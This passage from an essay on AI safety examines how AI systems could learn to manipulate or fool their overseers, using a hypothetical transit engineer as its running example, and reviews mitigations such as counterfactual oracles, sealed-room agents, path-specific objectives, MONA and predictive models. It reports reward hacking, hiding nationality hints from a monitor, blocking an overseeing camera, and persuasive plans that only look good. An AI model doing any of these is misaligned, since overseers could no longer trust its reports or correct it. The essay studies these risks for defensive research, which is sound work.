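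The designs were not fitted to individuals, yet the mild patterns doubled the success rate of a neutral design. By comparison, a single yes-or-no observation can at most double the success rate of the best general message, which is a harder standard to beat than a neutral design.

People can be manipulated even when they are trying to resist. In a later experiment that the Law School describes, Strahilevitz and other researchers had more than 1,700 people sign up for a realistic but fake video streaming service and make six choices about privacy. They told half of the participants to protect their privacy as much as possible. Many people in that half still gave up privacy when the design preselected the less private option, made important information less visible or required extra clicks to refuse. These tactics worked on people across income, age and education levels.

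One of the designs repeatedly asked people to reconsider a privacy-protective choice. This is technically a small feedback loop, because the page reacts to what the person just chose, but the designers wrote the reaction in advance and it was the same for everyone. The preselected options and hidden information involved no feedback loop.

An engineer would study a transit plan more carefully than most people study a sign-up page, but would still see it through an interface. Suppose a vendor supplies planning software to 40 cities and finds that engineers approve more plans when the transfer times are on the last tab. If the vendor makes this the standard layout, the software can exploit an engineer's habit without having any record of it.

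### Choosing among outputs

People also select for persuasive outputs without meaning to, for example when developers reject odd-looking plans and repair the system. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant call this "outer-loop" optimization. In "in-loop" optimization, the system itself searches for plans that people will approve. The outer loop is weaker partly because it operates less often. A system may compare thousands of drafts for every plan a developer reads.

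The simplest kind of selection by people is to request n outputs and keep the best, which is called best-of-n sampling. A standard measure of how much this changes what people receive is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ q(y) × ln[q(y) / p(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability of getting output y from a single request, and q(y) is its probability after choosing among n. The result is in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that

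D ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the limit is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. For a million drafts, it is about 12.8.

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper limit. In their example, a system produces two outputs equally often, and D never exceeds 0.69 however many outputs someone requests. The formula is nearly exact when n is not too large and every individual output is very unlikely, as a particular 40-page report would be.

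The limit shows that choosing among a few outputs can't make a rare trick common. An engineer can pick a deceptive plan only if the system has produced one. If one plan in 1,000 contains the trick, the chance that at least one of 16 plans contains it is about 1.6%, so the engineer's choice can't raise the risk above that. Among a million plans, the trick is almost certain to appear, and picking the plan that looks best may well select one that contains it.

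But the limit applies only to how far the choice shifts the mix of outputs, and the shift may be towards good plans or towards plans that merely look good. Suppose that half of a system's plans are visibly bad, 45% are good, and 5% are bad but look even better than the good ones. An engineer who always picks the best-looking plan would do as follows:

| Plans to choose from | Limit on D (nats) | Chosen plan is good | Chosen plan only looks good |
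|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 65% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 75% | 19% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 66% | 34% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 44% | 56% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4% | 96% |

Choosing among four plans helps the engineer a lot, but choosing among 16 is slightly worse than accepting the first plan offered. If the deceptive 5% looked as bad as they were, the best-looking of 16 plans would almost always be good, and the limit on D would still be 1.84.

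How the engineer selects a plan matters as much as how many plans there are. Suppose the engineer looks at one plan at a time and accepts the first that seems acceptable. Of every 50 plans that would pass, 45 are good, so the accepted plan has a 90% chance of being good. That chance stays the same however many plans the engineer rejects first, as long as the system doesn't change its plans in response. The problem in the table arises because the engineer always prefers the most impressive plan.

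The rise and fall in the table also occurs in practice when software does the choosing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied optimizing a model's outputs against an imperfect reward model, using a separate "gold" reward model as the standard of true quality. Best-of-n sampling tended to produce both the improvement and the later damage at a lower D than reinforcement learning did, so the harm at a given number of nats can depend on the method.

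Stronger selection doesn't always lower quality in the end. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies four possible patterns as selection becomes stronger: true quality may keep improving, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that quality still rose and then fell with ordinary best-of-n sampling, but avoided this with a method that lowers the scores of outputs unlike the reward model's training data. An engineer might similarly give extra checks to any plan that looks both unusually good and unlike earlier ones.

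Selection has a much larger effect when developers repeatedly train the system to imitate the chosen outputs. Choosing one output from 16 can make any given output at most 16 times as likely, since it has only 16 chances to appear. A second round after training can multiply the probability by up to 16 again. After five rounds, the limit is 16⁵, or about a million, so a trick that first appeared in one draft per million could become routine. Beirami and colleagues note that the developers of the language model Llama 2 trained it on outputs selected by best-of-n sampling.

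### Typical people and one engineer

A defender of the argument about observation can reply that these loops teach a system about people in general. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on average. They make an exception for raters who converse with the model, because a conversation reveals something about the rater.

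An engineer who differs from the people behind the ratings has some protection. The students in the study by Wen and colleagues wrote only a few simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. A model trained to pass simple tests would have had less success with someone who always tried very large numbers. An engineer who checks what most engineers skip would be protected in the same way, at least until that check becomes common enough to influence the training.

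General influence is enough when the weakness comes from the situation rather than the person, as with the failed bookings, which nobody could see however careful they were. It is also enough when a system has many overseers and failed attempts do it little harm. A trick that works on one engineer in 20 will probably fail in any given city, but if 200 cities use the same system, it will get a bad plan approved in about ten of them.

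The reply also assumes that the raters are many and anonymous. A city might adapt a planning system by training it on verdicts from the two engineers in its transit office. The system would then have information about how they judge plans before it was first used, and a rule about run-time observation would come too late to prevent that.

When the engineer chooses among 16 plans, the system does not even need that information. If this engineer never checks transfer times, that blind spot shapes the choice, and a plan with terrible transfers and an attractive map has a good chance of winning.

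## What restricting observation at run time would cut, miss and cost

Premise 4 of the argument about observation is that developers can restrict what a system observes of its overseers while keeping the system useful. In the transit case, developers would have to do more than ban conversation, because the system also gets information about the engineer in other ways.

### What reaches the system without a conversation

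| Channel | What it can reveal about the engineer | What the city loses by closing it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | Which goals the engineer stresses or leaves out | Requests in plain language |
| Documents the engineer wrote | Opinions, habits and past decisions | Local knowledge, such as why an earlier route failed |
| Verdicts on plans | What the engineer accepts | A simple sign of whether a plan was good enough |
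| Corrections and follow-up tasks | What the engineer notices | Repairs to a plan that is nearly right |
| Stored memory | All of this, over months or years | Continuity between projects |

A ban on interaction feedback would not affect the first instruction or the documents, because only the verdicts, corrections and follow-up tasks can be responses to something the system did. Information the city withholds can also reach the system indirectly. If the city withholds a verdict on the new routes but then asks the system to place bus stops along them, the request implies that the engineer approved them.

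A yes-or-no verdict carries at most 1 bit of information, so 20 verdicts carry at most 20 bits. In principle, that is enough to distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, different profiles of an engineer.

In practice the number is far smaller. If an engineer approves 90% of plans, each verdict carries only 0.47 bits on average, and 20 of them could distinguish fewer than 700 profiles. Much of that information is about the plans rather than the engineer. Suppose half of all engineers check transfer times and approve a plan with poor transfers 20% of the time, while the other half approve it 80% of the time. One verdict on such a plan carries 0.28 bits about whether the engineer checks transfer times. If each of 20 plans happened to test a different habit equally well, the verdicts would carry 5.6 bits, enough to distinguish about 47 profiles. Most plans are much poorer tests. If the two kinds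 of engineer approve a plan 45% and 55% of the time, 20 such verdicts carry less than 0.15 bits about the habit.

A few bits can still matter, since ten well-chosen yes-or-no observations could in theory turn a trick that works once in a thousand attempts into one that always works. Written comments carry information much faster than verdicts, since an engineer who sends one of 1,000 equally likely comments conveys about 10 bits at once. The city could limit each review to at most 3 bits with a form that offers only approval or one of seven standard reasons for rejection.

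### Single-use systems and their costs

The most direct remedy is to remove observation altogether. The city could start a fresh copy of the system for each task, give it a specification, collect one plan and delete the copy, so that no copy ever receives a response to its own work.

Feedback could still reach the AI through the people using it. If the engineer rejects a plan, rewrites the specification and starts another copy, the new specification reflects the reason for the rejection. After ten rounds, it is effectively a record of what this engineer objects to. A colleague could weaken the effect by restating each complaint in standard terms, such as "the average wait in zone 7 must be below 12 minutes". This would keep the information about the buses and remove most of what could be learned about the engineer from the original wording.

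A single-use copy also cannot ask what the engineer meant. Suppose a request contains three ambiguous words, such as "comfortable", and the system guesses the meaning of each correctly 80% of the time. It will get all three right only about 51% of the time. Three short questions might have clarified them. The engineer can write longer instructions, but these reveal more to the system in advance. The worst outcome is a misreading that nobody notices because the plan looks fine. A clarifying question might have exposed it before the engineer had a plan to approve.

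The system could submit a separate plan for every reading of the request. If three words each have two readings, that makes eight plans. But this would replace one danger to the city with another, because an engineer who picks the most impressive of many plans may pick one that only looks good.

Restricting observation makes a system only slightly less useful when it designs a transit network to score well on an agreed formula, as AlphaTransit does. The loss is much greater when people make requests in plain language, because they often find out what they want by correcting a first attempt.

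### An oracle that gains nothing from its readers

Withholding observation does not change what a system gains from influencing people. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites an argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating a misaligned "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, offers little guarantee of safety. People still act on the answers, and a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Several designs are therefore meant to remove the incentive to influence people, whatever the system can see.

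Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst, which is an oracle of unlimited intelligence with at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads the answer would remove any benefit from persuading the reader, but would also leave it no reason to answer well. Their "counterfactual oracle" avoids this problem by earning rewards only from answers that nobody reads:

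1. The oracle answers a question about something measurable, such as a company's future profit.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automated program waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

One suitable reward after an erasure is −(outcome − answer)². The oracle then does best by giving the outcome it would expect if nobody read its answer. Wording that would sway a reader brings no extra reward, because the oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

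The drawback is that the predictions describe what would happen if no one read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for those that people read. By the same formula, an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of predictions that people read would do best to predict 10.5 for this company, which would then come true.

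*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to act on the forecasts to stop them from coming true, so a self-fulfilling oracle is especially unhelpful to them. It proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning.

The original design would suit only some of the transit office's questions. The city could ask how many people would use a new tram line in its first year, but if the answer were erased, the city would have to build the line anyway and count the passengers. It also could not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and predict what would happen once people had read the second one's answer.

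A complete plan is harder still, because someone has to read it before anyone can build the network. A simulator could score the plan unread, but only on qualities that somebody has already turned into a formula. The design cannot reward a system for comfort as the engineer would judge it.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design that keeps human judgement. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen, types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps give no reward. The agent maximizes its reward for the current episode only. That reward is final before anything the agent has said can affect the outside world, so it gains nothing from acquiring power there.

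The agent could still have a reason to influence the outside world if it concludes that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, since someone could alter that number after the door opens. To address this, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour models of its world that need little memory during an episode. They assume that modelling the outside world as well as the room takes extra memory, and prove that, if so, a strong enough penalty on memory makes the agent very likely to end up with no reason to influence the outside world. The agent also eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The algorithm needs far too much computation to run, so the proof applies to an ideal that practical systems might approximate.

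The operator gets much less protection than the outside world. The agent observes every reply, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only as far as the operator can recognize correctness. They consider this failure tolerable because the operator can learn from it. For example, after discovering a faulty proposal, the operator could ask the agent for the best argument against the next one. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a follow-up, still has a person reward some tasks, such as constructing good arguments, because nobody knows how to reward them automatically.

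For the transit office, the room would allow the feedback loop that restricting observation is meant to prevent. The agent's goals would not cover anything that happened after the engineer left with the plan, including whether the buses ran well. A plan that fooled the engineer would still cause harm once the city built it.

### Leaving people's opinions out of the objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove specifically the incentive to change people's minds. They call a part of the world "delicate" if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example, since few people would trust a developer to specify which beliefs a system should encourage.

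Their method rewards a system only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. To evaluate an action, the developers calculate the reward as if the delicate part were in the state it would have reached under some default action.

Suppose the engineer's priorities are delicate. Plan A earns 5 points by shortening waits and another 10 because its report persuades the engineer to care less about access for disabled passengers. Plan B earns 8 points by shortening waits and doesn't change the engineer's priorities. Ordinary training favours A by 15 points to 8, but a path-specific objective favours B by 8 to 5 because it doesn't count the 10 points that came from changing the engineer's mind.

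The system may still change the engineer's priorities as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition that the delicate part must be stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but not when someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but say that proving anything stable is an open challenge. Developers can also measure by experiment only the effects that occur within a single step. For the rest, they would need a causal model of how reports change an engineer's mind, which is itself detailed knowledge about people.

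The problem is deeper if the reward is the engineer's approval, which depends on what the engineer believes about the plan. If those beliefs are delicate too, a clear and honest explanation gets no more reward than a blank page. The method works only if some of the reward comes from a measure that doesn't depend on the engineer's beliefs, such as simulated waiting times.

### Rewarding one step at a time

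An influencer can also gain by waiting, as the adversary in the investment game did by repaying people generously at first. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", that does not reward a system for learning such strategies.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize its total reward over many steps, so an early action can pay off by setting up a later one. MONA trains each action only on

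immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, using the same rewards for both.

| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests so simple that bad programs passed | Lower measured scores but better programs |
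| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the new text | Wording that hinted at nationality | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera, in a simple grid world | Blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes | Pushing in one box |

The first two tasks used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the loan task, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time, so it was useful to hide a hint about nationality in the rewritten application. A second model monitored the rewritten applications for mentions of nationality and found almost nothing to penalize, whereas MONA avoided the cheating without anyone having to detect it.

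The estimate has to be independent of real outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on a separate, fixed model's decisions about the rewritten applications, the hints about nationality returned.

If each transit plan counted as one step, MONA would not reward the system for submitting sound plans for a year in order to slip a bad one past a trusting engineer. It would not prevent a single misleading report. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot stop a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear within one response, and that the system still has an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well. The original worry about audits came from that same incentive.

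MONA can also reduce performance, because a system learns only strategies that make sense to its overseer in advance. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, one of its moves looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably not have played it. Similarly, an engineer might give low approval to an odd-looking network that would have worked very well. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of the time with MONA, because better monitoring could still catch most cheating. They expected monitoring to become insufficient as systems grew more capable.

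### Systems that only predict

Another approach is to build a system with no objective involving its readers. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue that a large language model may be best understood as a predictor of the text that people collect from the world, much as another model might predict what a camera will show. Given a prompt, the model predicts what would come next if that text existed. The city could supply the title page of a report by an outstanding planning team and let the model predict the rest.

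A pure predictor chooses each output because it is the best prediction available, not to win the engineer's approval. But it might predict what someone who wants that approval would write. Planners generally write reports to get their plans approved, so an accurate prediction of such a report would be persuasive too. Hubinger and colleagues are especially concerned that a model might unexpectedly predict the output of another AI system, perhaps a malicious one.

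The city also can specify only what appears in the text, not what is true. Hubinger and colleagues use an example from earlier research, in which a camera guards a diamond. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera, and a model that predicts only the camera's images would not show that the diamond was gone. Similarly, if the city asked for a plan that had received an excellent review, the model could predict either a good plan or one that fooled its reviewer.

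Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI", a related design, would have no goals of its own. It would form theories to explain its observations and estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. A probability alone leaves less room for persuasion than a report does, but the engineer would still have to decide how much to trust it.

### Limiting what the output can contain

All of these designs can still produce an influential document, so a city might restrict the document instead. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", can choose only from a list of answers that its developers consider safe. If the city drew up 32 candidate networks by other means, the system could reply with just the number of the best one, which carries 5 bits. A 40-page report of 100,000 characters carries roughly 100,000 bits, using a common rough estimate of one bit per character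 for English.

An oracle that answers only with a number can't flatter anyone or bury a weak point in an appendix, but the number can still be wrong, and the city may have no obvious way to tell. When an oracle chooses between research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both its choice and a randomly chosen project, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turned out. The transit office could run cheap trials of two bus routes in this way, but it could hardly build two tram networks to compare them.

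A short answer can also change what it describes. If the oracle names the district where a new station would be busiest, developers may build homes there and make the answer true. Answers that are harmless individually may also be harmful together. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question with 1,024 possible answers. Answering it takes 10 bits, but only 5-bit answers seem safe. The questioner can safely ask two oracles for half the answer each only if the first half can be checked and rewarded before the second is requested.

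A less drastic version would allow only route maps, timetables and a fixed set of figures that separate software calculates, with no free text. Unlike a restriction on observation, this would limit persuasion that works on engineers in general. It would also prevent the system from explaining unusual plans, such as a route with a detour, which are the ones that most need explaining.

### Garrabrant and Shah on feedback about reasoning

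The same conflict between protecting overseers and hearing from them recurs throughout *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). In this conversation, Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Thoughts on Human Models*, and DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah discuss whether researchers should put more effort into AI systems that do not model people.

Garrabrant wanted such systems mainly because it is hard to tell legitimate modelling of people from manipulation. An inspector might find it easier to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. Garrabrant thought it plausible, though far from certain, that these systems could do powerful scientific work that could help make the world safe from AI.

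Shah replied that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task and much less on whether people provide its training feedback. For example, a system trained on physics with human feedback would mostly learn physics.

During the conversation, Shah accepted an exception. People can give feedback on a system's results or on the reasoning behind them. The transit engineer might say that a network is too slow, or that the system was wrong to assume passengers never change buses. Feedback on reasoning contains more information about how people think than feedback on results does. Using made-up numbers, Shah suggested that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten but add only 1% to what a marketing system already has.

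Shah still wanted people to give this feedback. Without it, a system has to use something like an evolutionary search to discover how to reason, and may end up with methods that work well but that nobody understands. Learning from people is also likely to be far easier. Shah added that ignorance of people would offer less protection as systems became more intelligent. A very capable system with goals of its own might seek more resources, find that people were in the way and quickly learn about them. Good oversight offers some hope of a system that is actually trying to help.

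Garrabrant argued that using human models and avoiding them carry different kinds of risk. He did not claim that avoiding them was safer overall, but he was satisfied with neither approach and thought researchers should explore the neglected one, avoidance, as well. Shah thought avoidance far less likely to succeed and would not have put resources into it. Much of their disagreement came from different expectations about how well people could oversee an AI system's reasoning.

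A transit system with restricted observation would still think about people, so an inspector would have to draw the hard distinction that Garrabrant hoped to avoid. If the engineer could not comment on the system's reasoning, the city would also lose some of the oversight that Shah relied on. Other reviewers could comment during training instead, but the system would learn from them what reviewers in general look for.

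Shah did favour steering AI towards tasks that need little knowledge of people, such as physics and engineering, and away from those such as sales and marketing. A city could make the same division within one project. One system could lay out the routes to maximize an agreed score, without free text or any reaction from the engineer, while city staff wrote the report and presented it to the council. Somebody would still have to turn "comfortable" into a formula, and a language model that helped with this would need general knowledge of people and answers to its questions.
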